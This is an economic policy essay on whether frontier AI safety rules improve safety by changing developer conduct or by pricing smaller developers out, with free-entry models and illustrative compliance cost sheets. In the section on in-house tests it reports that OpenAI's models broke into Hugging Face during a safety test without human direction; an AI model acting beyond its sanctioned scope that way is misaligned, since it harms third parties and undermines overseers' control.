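# Do AI safety rules work by reducing the number of developers? Compliance costs as a barrier to entry

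## What does it mean to say that safety rules shrink the AI field?

AI safety rules are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to test those models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report serious incidents. Supporters usually argue that such rules ease competitive pressure. A developer that fears falling behind has a reason to cut testing short and delay security work, even if it would rather not, because a rival that skips these steps will release its model first. A rule that binds every developer removes much of that reason, because rivals must take the same steps.

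Suppose a government passes a safety rule and competition then eases, with developers testing for longer and fewer of them rushing out a model to answer a rival. The *conduct effect* is the part of this change that comes from the same developers behaving more carefully. The *entry effect* is the part that comes from having fewer developers, because testing and security cost so much that some gave up and others never started. Most real rules would probably have some of both, and the two effects look much the same from outside.

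### Racing, safety floors and the companies involved

*Racing* means that developers spend less time or money on safety than they would if rivals were not close behind or ahead of them. A company that would neglect testing even without competitors is careless rather than racing, and a company can move very fast without racing if it would have spent the same on safety anyway. The distinction matters because removing competitors may reduce racing but does nothing about carelessness, whereas a legal minimum applies to careless companies too.

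The leading companies seem to feel this pressure. Rozen reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that leaders of some of the industry's largest companies called for a slower pace of development in September 2026. Any of them could have slowed down alone, so the appeal suggests, but does not prove, that they worried about what rivals would do in the meantime. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised that the company would slow or stop on its own when a risk became unacceptable. Lehane also argued that technical work inside individual laboratories would not be enough, and that the industry needed shared standards on when to slow down. This argument is about how laboratories behave, so it would hold even if every laboratory stayed in business.

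A *safety floor* is a legally binding minimum of testing, security or safeguards that every developer within the rule's scope must meet. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a fairly full example in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas. Developers would also have to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief who copies them has the model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had already proposed many of these measures in *Frontier AI Regulation*, including risk assessments before release, scrutiny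 by outside experts, and monitoring afterwards. They discussed licensing as one way to enforce such standards and warned that regulators could go too far and stifle innovation.

The word "binding" excludes much of what developers do now. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). But the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A signatory under commercial pressure could drop the promise, and a company that never signed has no obligation under it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wants legislation to require independent monitors for all AI companies.

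An *incumbent* is a firm already established in the market, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models near the highest level of capability at the time. Most frontier developers are incumbents, but a rich newcomer may reach the frontier, and an established firm may fall behind it. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models partly by danger, as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and a model can trail the best by some distance and still pose such risks. The frontier also moves, and Lehane expects models from around the world to come increasingly close to where it is today. A rule with a fixed threshold would therefore cover more developers over time, including some with far less money than the leaders.

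At the end of 2026 the top of the field is small. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report naming Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models. The December accord adds Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate their models before release. Developers in several countries are further behind, and some of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The laws in force deal mostly with transparency and require developers to write and publish plans for managing severe risks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state and international rules, legislators in both California and New York at some stage included a duty to use outside evaluators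 but removed it before the bill became law. Illinois kept such a duty. The debate shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Amodei, whose company had backed the transparency laws, called for binding rules, and in September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory ones. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of that month. By early December, however, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills, none of them yet law, that would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

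### What depends on the answer

If safety rules work mainly through the conduct effect, a government can have many developers and still have safe ones. It could help newcomers meet the rules, for instance with grants or a public testing laboratory, and lose little safety. If the rules work mainly through the entry effect, the added safety comes from concentrating control of the technology among fewer developers. Helping newcomers would then reduce the benefit, because it would bring back the competitors whose absence had made the race less intense.

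The same question applies to proposals to break up large AI companies. Suppose a government splits one company into three independent developers and, worried that three will race harder than one, also imposes a strict safety floor. Each successor must then pay for its own testing staff, security and dealings with the regulator from a smaller budget. If one closes and another sells itself to a larger rival, the safety rule has partly reversed the breakup. If all three can meet the floor and stay in business, the two policies are compatible.

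Companies that ask for regulation tend to deny that there is a conflict. Lehane would apply frontier requirements to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, leave startups and small developers alone, and says that a federal framework should not entrench incumbents. On this view, the framework should even reduce the concentration of power, because public standards would replace the rules that laboratories now largely set for themselves. The argument has some force, but it concerns who writes the rules, and a regulator could take over that power while the number of laboratories fell. The exemption for small developers is also limited, because it protects a startup only while the startup stays well behind, and ends at about the point where it becomes a serious rival to the leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, is more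 suspicious of the motive and remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

A thought experiment helps separate the conduct effect from the entry effect. Imagine that the government paid every developer's full cost of compliance, including the income lost while a model waited for its tests. No developer would leave because of the expense, so almost all of the remaining improvement in safety would come from the conduct effect. Now suppose the government instead charged each developer a fee equal to that cost but required no safety work. If the race became less intense, it could only be because the fee had reduced the number of developers. Developers who face fewer rivals may also choose to do more than the law requires. That extra care belongs to the entry effect, since it would disappear if the missing rivals came back.

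### Four links

The claim that safety rules work mainly by shrinking the field combines four claims. Each could be false and needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Compliance is costly.
2. The cost removes developers or deters new ones.
3. A smaller field races less.
4. The resulting calm matters more than the change in how developers behave.

The relevant cost of a safety rule is what it adds to a developer's existing spending. A company that would run a test anyway spends little more if the test becomes compulsory. By Lehane's account, OpenAI already required an alignment evaluation (a check on whether a model acts as its developers intend) before it deployed its Astra model more widely inside the company. A newcomer with no such procedure would have to build one. The existing state laws are a poor guide to what strict minimum requirements would cost, because CSIS found that the bills that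 passed were the modest ones that mirror industry practice, while the most demanding proposals failed. If few developers left the field after those laws, that would be weak evidence about the effects of compulsory outside testing.

A cost can also be large without driving anybody out. A profitable company may simply earn less or charge its customers more. A company that cannot afford the cost can avoid closing by keeping its models below the threshold at which the rule applies, building products on another developer's model, or merging. The first two options still remove a competitor from the frontier, but a count of bankruptcies would miss them because the company survives. Deterrence is even harder to observe, since a company that nobody founded leaves no record. Developers may also drop out for reasons unrelated to money. If a regulator blocks a model because it is dangerous, and the developer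 cannot fix it, the field shrinks because the rule worked as intended. Cheaper testing would not help that developer, but it would bring back one that has a safe model and cannot pay to prove it.

A smaller field does not necessarily race less. Two closely matched companies may press each other harder than six that are far apart, and the effect also depends on who leaves. If the rule removes only companies too far behind to worry the leaders, the leaders have no new reason to slow down. A national rule also doesn't remove developers abroad, whose progress may worry the remaining companies as much as before. The worst outcome here is that the rule concentrates the industry and the survivors keep racing. Critics who say that regulation entrenches large companies need only show that it raises costs and that those costs drive developers out, but anyone who counts a smaller field as a safety benefit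 must also show that the remaining developers race less.

Even if all of that is true, the entry effect may still be the smaller one. Suppose a testing rule drives out one trailing developer and makes each of the others test for months longer. The exit may have reduced competitive pressure a little, but most of the gain in safety comes from the longer tests. The entry effect could be the larger one under a rule that copies what the leading companies already do. Those companies would hardly change their conduct, except that they could no longer abandon the practice under pressure. Most of the rule's effect would fall on the companies behind them, which would have to raise their standards or leave.

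## How does a fixed compliance cost reduce the number of firms?

Two safety rules that cost a developer the same amount may have very different effects on the number of developers. The effect depends on the form of the cost and its size relative to the developer's market.

### Four forms of compliance cost

A *fixed cost* stays the same however much a firm sells. A developer that must commission an outside test of each new model pays the same whether the model attracts a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a small firm pays far more per customer. Hviid and Olczak (2015) write in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that compliance costs are typically fixed.

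A *per-unit cost* grows roughly in proportion to a developer's sales. A duty to screen every conversation for attempts to build a weapon would impose this kind of cost. Large and small developers can both pass much of it on to customers because their rivals face the same increase.

A *sunk cost* is money that a firm cannot get back by leaving the market. A developer that closes can resell some of its computers, but it cannot recover what it spent on a safety report for its abandoned model. An established firm ignores the sunk costs it has already paid when deciding whether to stay, but a newcomer must count them in full when deciding whether to enter. A one-off sunk cost therefore tends to keep newcomers out without driving established firms away. It also makes entry riskier. Schmalensee's *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (2004) shows this with a model in which firms learn only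 after investing whether they can operate at a profit. A developer that must train a model before finding out whether it will pass a safety test takes a similar risk.

A firm waiting for approval loses the income it would have earned in that time. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) cites a finding that gas sold across US state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs of federal review, including delay. An established AI developer can keep selling its previous model during the wait, while a newcomer has to pay salaries with nothing to sell.

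### Is a cost that everyone pays a barrier to entry?

Economists have two main definitions of a *barrier to entry*. A safety rule that costs every developer the same is a barrier under Joe Bain's definition but not under George Stigler's. Bain counted anything that lets established firms hold their prices above the lowest achievable average cost in the long run without attracting newcomers. Stigler counted only costs that a newcomer must bear and that firms already in the industry do not.

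Suppose a rule requires every developer to spend $50 million on testing. Under Stigler's definition this is not a barrier to entry, because the incumbents pay it too. Under Bain's it can be one, because a newcomer will enter only if it expects to earn back the extra $50 million, so the incumbents can raise prices further before anyone new enters. People who defend a rule because it treats everyone alike are in effect using Stigler's definition, while people who object that it keeps startups out are usually using Bain's.

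Schmalensee sides with Bain, at least for competition law, because in a model with one established firm and many possible newcomers, the number that enter depends only on the newcomers' own cost. The incumbent's past spending doesn't matter because the incumbent can't recover it. Stigler could therefore find no barrier in a market that is closed to newcomers, or a large one in a market that is wide open. The same reasoning applies to the entry effect, which depends on the number of developers, not on whether the rule treated them equally.

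Stigler's definition is still useful for identifying rules that appear to treat all firms equally but don't. If a law exempts models already on sale, newcomers bear a cost that incumbents avoided, and that cost is a barrier under both definitions.

Bain's conclusion needs qualifying if a firm can recover its whole fixed cost when it leaves the market. Newcomers could then enter whenever prices rose, take a quick profit and leave, and the threat of this would keep prices down. Most spending on safety tests cannot be recovered, so this exception probably does not apply to AI developers.

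### How many firms a market can hold

The standard derivation of the number of firms starts from the Cournot model, in which firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. *Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, gives this derivation in its simplest form.

Set the highest price that any customer would pay at 1. If the firms together produce a quantity X, the price is 1 − X/S, where S is the size of the market. Production costs nothing beyond the fixed cost, so a firm that produces x earns x(1 − X/S). One more unit brings in the price, 1 − X/S, but also lowers the price of the firm's other units, which costs it x/S. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

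1 − X/S = x/S

With n identical firms, X is n times x, so each firm produces S/(n+1) and the price is 1/(n+1). Multiplying the two gives what each firm earns before its fixed cost, which is its gross profit:

gross profit per firm = S/(n+1)²

An additional firm hurts the others twice, because it takes some of their customers and also pushes down the price.

Now let each firm pay a fixed cost F to take part. Firms keep entering as long as the gross profit covers F, so entry stops when (n+1)² is about S/F. The number of firms is therefore

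n = √(S/F) − 1, rounded down.

A rule that adds a fixed compliance cost C raises each firm's fixed cost from F to F + C. Because of the square root, the number of firms falls more slowly than the cost rises. The total fixed cost would have to quadruple to halve n + 1.

In the more general version of the model in Polo's *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2016), a per-unit cost reduces the margin on each sale but doesn't change the fixed cost F. It can also make a firm leave the market, but the firm first passes much of the cost on to customers.

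### The same rule in two markets

The following numbers are illustrative, and each covers one generation of models. At the frontier, S is $400 billion and F, the cost of developing a model and bringing it to market, is $10 billion. The value of F matches a 2024 forecast that training a single leading model could cost $10 billion in 2026, reported by Princeton University (2025) in notes on a talk by the economist Anton Korinek. S is the quantity that customers would take at a price of zero, multiplied by the highest price anyone would pay. It is much larger than sales, which would be about $56 billion with five firms.

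The second market consists of *second-tier developers*, companies that train their own general-purpose models but are some way behind the leaders in capability or money. In this market, S is $4 billion and F is $100 million. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a gap of this kind, with an expensive premium tier above a mass market of open models that cost about a thousandth as much to develop.

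| | Frontier | Second tier |
|---|---|---|
| Market size (S) | $400 billion | $4 billion |
| Fixed cost per firm (F) | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Firms the market can hold | 5 | 5 |
| Gross profit of each firm | $11.1 billion | $111 million |
| Profit after fixed cost | $1.1 billion | $11 million |
| Compliance cost that removes the fifth firm | above $1.1 billion | above $11 million |
| Firms left after a $50 million rule | 5 | 4 |

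Both markets support five firms because S/F is 40 in each. A sixth frontier developer would earn only about $8.2 billion, too little to cover its $10 billion fixed cost. A rule that costs each developer $50 million takes less than a twentieth of a frontier firm's profit, so none leave. In the second tier, the same rule raises the fixed cost to $150 million. Five firms would earn only $111 million each, too little to cover that cost, so one leaves. The remaining four earn $160 million each, enough to stay in the market, and the price rises by 20 percent.

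The exact thresholds depend on how much profit the fifth firm made before the rule. If the market were slightly smaller, that firm would only break even, and almost any compliance cost would remove it. If the market were nearly large enough for a sixth firm, the fifth could bear a cost of about 36 percent of F, which is $3.6 billion at the frontier but only $36 million in the second tier. A $50 million rule would therefore remove a firm from any second-tier market that holds five firms with these fixed costs. If development cost only $10 million in the second tier, as the thousandfold gap would imply, and the market were proportionally smaller, the same rule would leave one firm out of five.

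Per-unit costs and delay don't single out the smaller market in this way. In a five-firm market, customers pay five-sixths of a per-unit cost, and the cost has to reach about 30 percent of the original price before the fifth firm leaves. By then, each firm would be paying roughly three times the fixed cost that would have made it leave. If an AI model sells for a year and every week of waiting is lost income, the fifth firm leaves once the wait exceeds about five weeks, in both tiers. The economic model probably understates the harm to newcomers, since it ignores the older products that support an incumbent during the wait.

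Losing a firm does not always harm the economy. A new firm gets part of its income by taking customers from other firms, which adds nothing overall, while its fixed cost uses up real resources. Free entry can therefore bring in too many firms. In AUEB's example, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and the same formula gives an ideal number of two or three in both illustrative markets. Polo adds that the result can reverse when firms sell different products and customers value variety. The calculation covers only prices and costs, so it does not show whether two or three developers would be safer than five, or whether so few should control the technology.

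### How a costly rule can help the firms that pay it

The four firms that remain in the second tier have one fewer competitor but pay more to operate, so whether they gain depends on how much the rule costs. Each made $11 million before the rule. With four firms, each makes $60 million minus the cost of compliance. They therefore gain from any rule that costs between about $11 million and $49 million, and their profit more than quadruples if the cost is just above $11 million. The $50 million rule leaves them with $10 million each, slightly less than they made before.

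Hviid and Olczak prove a general version of this result. A rise in fixed costs just large enough to remove one firm benefits the firms that stay, even though their own costs rise by the same amount. The proof requires only that each additional competitor reduce the profit per firm by less than the one before, which is true in all Cournot models and many others. Suppose a market has five firms. Before the rise, each firm's profit is at most the amount it would lose if a sixth entered, because otherwise the sixth would have entered already. After the rise, each of the four remaining firms makes a profit equal to the amount it would lose if a fifth entered, which is larger. A firm that could choose the size of the increase would raise costs until it was the only firm left.

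This result depends on the firm knowing it will survive. In a market of identical firms, no firm can be sure of that, so the argument applies to a company with some advantage, such as more money or influence over how the rule is written. By contrast, a rise in per-unit costs is typically not profitable for a firm if it raises the firm's costs by as much as its rivals'.

The broader idea appeared earlier in Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), which compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in the market, because a competitor with higher costs produces less and lets the large firm charge more. In their model, a dominant firm competes with a fringe of small ones and profits from the strategy if its price rises by more than its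 average cost. They give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

This describes a frontier developer's position better than the free-entry model does. In the two illustrative markets, a frontier company gains nothing when a second-tier developer closes, because the two never compete. Real frontier and second-tier companies do compete, since many customers could use either a premium model or a cheap one. A frontier company would therefore benefit from a testing rule that cost it 0.5 percent of its fixed costs and a second-tier rival 50 percent, even if the rule changed nothing at the frontier.

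Stigler went further and argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry with political influence could ask the government for cash, but new firms would enter to claim a share. Controlling entry keeps the benefit for existing firms, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek that control. He mainly tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which had an obvious public purpose because heavy trucks damage roads. As expected, limits were looser in states with better roads. But they were also looser where many farmers owned trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served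 two or more and so competed with the railway.

People often cite the article as the source of the theory of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. A fifty-year reassessment in the online magazine ProMarket lists the "as a rule" claim first among the article's weaknesses, as an overstatement. Stigler's own results support a more modest reading, since the quality of the roads mattered as well as the interests of railways and farmers. Stigler also saw limits to what an industry could get. Small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, and the oil import quotas of 1959 gave the smallest refineries about three times as large an allowance, relative to their size, as the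 largest. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version of Stigler's theory, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule may do good on balance and still favour large, established firms because they can bear its costs more easily.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules find political support. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and expected companies to welcome the removal of expensive ones, but some companies feared it. Yandle compares this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, profit because their legal competitors must shut. The Baptists supply the public justification, and both groups get what they want. Regulators also have a reason to support simple rules that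 apply to everyone, since these are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. But such rules are also likely to impose the same fixed cost on firms of very different sizes.

None of these theories implies that the Baptists are wrong. A testing requirement could both prevent a disaster and enrich the companies that lobbied for it. Whether a company benefits from a rule is weak evidence about whether the rule improves safety.

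### Firms also raise fixed costs themselves

In the free-entry model, a larger market holds more firms. If a frontier developer could enter for $100 million, as in the second tier, a $400 billion market would have room for 62 firms. It has room for only five because the fixed cost of entry, F, is also a hundred times larger at the frontier, and no law caused that difference.

In 1991 the economist John Sutton explained how a market can grow without supporting more firms. In some industries firms can attract customers by spending more on research or advertising, and the reward for having the best product grows with the market. Each firm then raises its fixed spending to keep up with the others, which uses up the extra income. Bakker's *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* applies this theory to early cinema. In the 1900s European producers at times supplied half of the American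 market. Spending then escalated as that market grew rapidly. European films had almost vanished from America by 1920, and eight companies came to dominate the international business.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that only a few companies could afford the rising cost of training frontier AI, well before any government required safety tests. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* estimates that the computation used in frontier training grows about 2.5 times a year, much faster than hardware gets cheaper. A small number of frontier developers is therefore poor evidence that regulation has kept others out. Rising training costs also make a fixed compliance cost matter less to frontier developers, because a $50 million test becomes a smaller share of their spending each time the cost of a model doubles. For developers who spend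 far less, the relative burden stays much the same.

### What the model leaves out

Real developers differ in how much testing they already do, so the added cost varies between them. The weakest firm may also have much less profit to absorb that cost than the average firm. It would then leave the market sooner than the model predicts, but its exit would affect the others less because it had few customers.

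The model also leaves out technical change, which has recently mattered more in AI than rising fixed costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that a standard index of concentration among AI model providers fell by 54 percent in the three years to early 2026, while the cost of frontier training rose. OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent in 18 months. The market was growing, and better model designs let some newcomers train at a fraction of the leaders' cost. The number of firms might therefore rise even if a compliance cost kept it lower than it would otherwise have been.

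Finally, firms in the model leave as soon as they make a loss, whereas investors may cover an AI developer's losses for years. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, reported that the leading companies' prices at the time barely covered their running costs, let alone the cost of training. Yet by then 16 laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4, with which OpenAI had led the field a year earlier, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Investors were betting on a far larger future market. For a company with such investors, the relevant S is the one they expect, and a compliance cost of $50 million is unlikely to deter them. Meta could give its models away because it earned its money from advertising. The rule is more likely to drive out a developer that depends on its current sales or whose investors already have doubts.

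## What would testing and security rules cost, and which AI developers could not pay?

The earlier example, in which a rule removed a second-tier developer, used an invented cost of $50 million. Real figures are scarce because developers rarely report what they spend on compliance, and most published estimates cover other laws and other kinds of company.

### Why the usual estimates are of little help

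The best-known estimates date from 2021, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the act would cost €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a small company that deployed one high-risk system. The Center based its figures on work by another think tank, CEPS. Researchers at CEPS objected that the Center had applied costs meant for a minority of AI systems to AI spending in general. Both think tanks were estimating the cost of rules for AI in areas such as hiring and credit. Neither estimate covers the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

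American estimates have a similar problem. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites a finding by Harvard Kennedy School researchers that a 200 percent increase in fixed compliance costs cuts a start-up's operating margin from 13 percent to minus 7 percent. A 20-point fall implies that the start-up was already spending 10 percent of its revenue on compliance. That share may fit the article's example, a three-person team that builds a tool for screening job applicants, but it is a poor guide to a company that trains models.

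*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". It describes an experiment in which three language models acted as compliance officers at companies subject to a Californian privacy rule and a federal rule. The models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official figures. That is a reason to suspect that the official figures are too low, but a simulated compliance officer's guess is not evidence of actual spending either.

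Company accounts offer only indirect evidence of compliance costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion against revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing capacity, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Compliance was evidently too small an expense to explain the loss.

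### Pricing the duties one by one

It is more useful to price each duty for a particular developer, as the cost sheet below does for two imaginary companies. The leader takes in and spends $50 billion a year, somewhat less than Anthropic's rate in late 2026. It spends $30 billion of that on computing, half of it for serving customers. The second-tier developer takes in $200 million a year and spends $600 million, or $50 million a month. It spends $300 million a year on computing, including $60 million for serving customers. A specialist costs either company $500,000 a year. Only the audit prices come from a published estimate. The other entries are assumptions meant to give a sense of scale.

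**In-house tests.** Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone carry out, for example, a biological or cyber attack. They require specialists and a growing amount of computing time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that tests of models' hacking skills were becoming prohibitively expensive to build because larger tests use more computation. A week earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test and without human direction, so developers may also have to pay for a more secure place to test. In the sheet, the leader needs 100 specialists and $50 million of computing, while the second-tier developer needs ten specialists and $2 million of computing. The smaller company has about an eightieth of the leader's budget but needs a tenth as many specialists because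 it has to check for the same dangers.

**Outside audits.** Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide audits into four levels according to how much confidence they justify:

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks to a few months, relying heavily on the company's own statements | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Spends months on one or more systems, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's tests | $1 million or more |
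| 3 | Monitors the whole company for years, with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Checks continuously for deliberate deception, including by inspecting hardware | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes these prices as having "very high uncertainty". It also rates level 3 as at least very difficult today and level 4 as infeasible, so the highest estimates are for services that auditors cannot yet reliably provide. The lower estimates could be too low for a company with several models, because a level 1 audit covers a single system and its conclusions soon go out of date. Automation might reduce the cost, though auditors may spend the savings on more computation. Even at ten times the estimate, a level 2 audit would cost $10 million, which Anthropic spent about every 75 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. For the second-tier developer, $10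 million is six days' spending.

**Safety staff and reporting.** Anthropic (2026) proposed rules in June that would require developers to publish a safety framework, a yearly certificate of compliance and a risk report every six months. Developers would also have to document each significantly more capable model and report serious incidents within 15 days. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois adds a requirement that developers give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns, update those who use it every month and send directors a summary every quarter.

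Smaller companies seem able to write a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies that had voluntarily published one, including Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. Following a framework costs more than writing it, especially if it includes security promises.

### Protecting the model from theft

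The research organisation RAND set out five security levels in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
4. The routine operations of the most capable state agencies.
5. The top-priority operations of those agencies.

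At the lower levels, a developer mostly needs good ordinary security and few people with access to the weights. By contrast, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers level 5, draws on US government standards for rooms that hold classified material and for blocking stray electronic signals that a spy could use to reconstruct data. Securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The same report finds that some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders (roughly level 3), while others have made no public promise.

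RAND defined the levels by the attacker rather than the price, and the cost of meeting them depends on how the developer works. The cost of security staff is easier to predict than the cost of lost computing time, which may be larger. Access checks slow researchers down, and a suspected break-in can halt a training run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says this loss complicates decisions about how to respond to attacks. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* puts the annual cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion in total. If security measures wasted 2 percent of the centre's computing time, the loss would be $170 million a year.

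Security rules could also delay construction. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre one year late costs more than $500 million over the centre's life. The estimate is for delays in getting permits and electricity, but a year spent vetting suppliers or shielding a building would presumably cost about as much.

At the highest security levels, the restrictions may matter more than the price. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility that a company could build today, with proven technology, to run AI models. Its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it suitable for national security work and pilot projects, but a start-up that keeps changing its product could hardly work under those limits.

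Companies have a reason not to bear these costs alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which recommends security level 2 for models that could help with certain weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. The company stresses that the whole field must adopt level 4. If only one developer did so, a thief could steal a similar model from a competitor.

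The cost sheet assumes that both companies lose 2 percent of their computing, and that the leader employs 200 security staff and the second-tier developer employs 20. These assumptions are closer to level 3 than to level 5.

As a safeguard, a developer may use a second AI model to check requests and answers for dangerous content. This uses computing power for every conversation, so the cost grows with sales. The sheet sets it at 5 percent of the computing that serves customers. After release, a developer of open-weight models cannot make users run the filter, so it avoids this cost but could not obey a rule that required a filter for all use.

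### What a month's delay costs

If a new model would increase the leader's revenue by 10 percent, or $5 billion a year, each month of delay costs it about $420 million in revenue, at least 700 times the price of a level 1 audit. If half of that revenue would go to serving the additional customers, the lost profit is $210 million. The loss is smaller if the delay keeps the model on sale for longer, or if the rule also delays competitors, so that fewer customers switch.

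A start-up that spends $50 million a month and has no income loses up to that amount for each month it waits. Its researchers can still do useful work on the next model, which reduces the loss. But if the start-up has $600 million in the bank, it has a year to release a product, and a month's wait uses up a twelfth of that time. The leader's $420 million is more than eight times as much, but only 0.8 percent of its yearly revenue.

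The length of the wait depends on how the rule works. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release. A rule requiring a full level 1 audit of every model before release could add weeks or months, unless the developer prepared the launch in the meantime. A shortage of auditors would make the wait longer, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

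Most current proposals would not make developers wait a fixed period before releasing a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would have auditors report once or twice a year rather than before each release. Anthropic's proposal would let an agency stop a developer from releasing more models until the developer corrected a violation, so companies that broke the rules would face the longest delays.

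### The bill for two developers

| Yearly cost, $ million | Leader | Second-tier developer |
|---|---|---|
| In-house tests | 100 | 7 |
| Outside audits | 5 | 1 |
| Safety framework and reporting | 20 | 3 |
| Protection of model weights | 700 | 16 |
| Safeguards that run with the model | 750 | 3 |
| Total without delay | 1,575 | 30 |
| Share of yearly spending | 3% | 5% |
| One month's delay | 420 | 50 |
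| Total with delay | 1,995 | 80 |
| Share of yearly spending | 4% | 13% |

The audit is the smallest item and the only one with a published price. Security and safeguards make up most of the leader's costs. They grow with the size of the business, so they behave largely like the per-unit costs in the economic model. In-house tests, audits and reporting are closer to fixed costs, and together they take about 1.8 percent of the second-tier developer's budget and 0.25 percent of the leader's. Delay adds more to the smaller company's costs than everything else combined.

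The security entry is the least certain. If security measures wasted 10 percent of computing instead of 2, the total cost, excluding delay, would be 8 percent of the leader's budget and 9 percent of the second-tier developer's, so stricter security would burden both about equally. But if it required a special building, the burden would be much heavier for the second-tier developer, because part of a building's cost is the same for everyone. A $100 million facility would take a sixth of the second-tier developer's yearly budget and 0.2 percent of the leader's.

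A developer may already do much of this work. If the leading developer already did 90 percent of it, a new rule that caused no delay would add about $160 million, or 0.3 percent of its spending. A second-tier developer that had done little testing would pay nearly the full $30 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights stay private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. An extra $30 million would add 10 percent to the cost of a $300 million model.

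### Which developers the rules cover

These costs apply only to developers the rule covers. A *coverage threshold* is the level of training computation, revenue or spending above which a rule applies. Legislators measure computation in *FLOP*, the number of individual arithmetic operations used in training. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP used ten times as much computation as one trained with 10^25.

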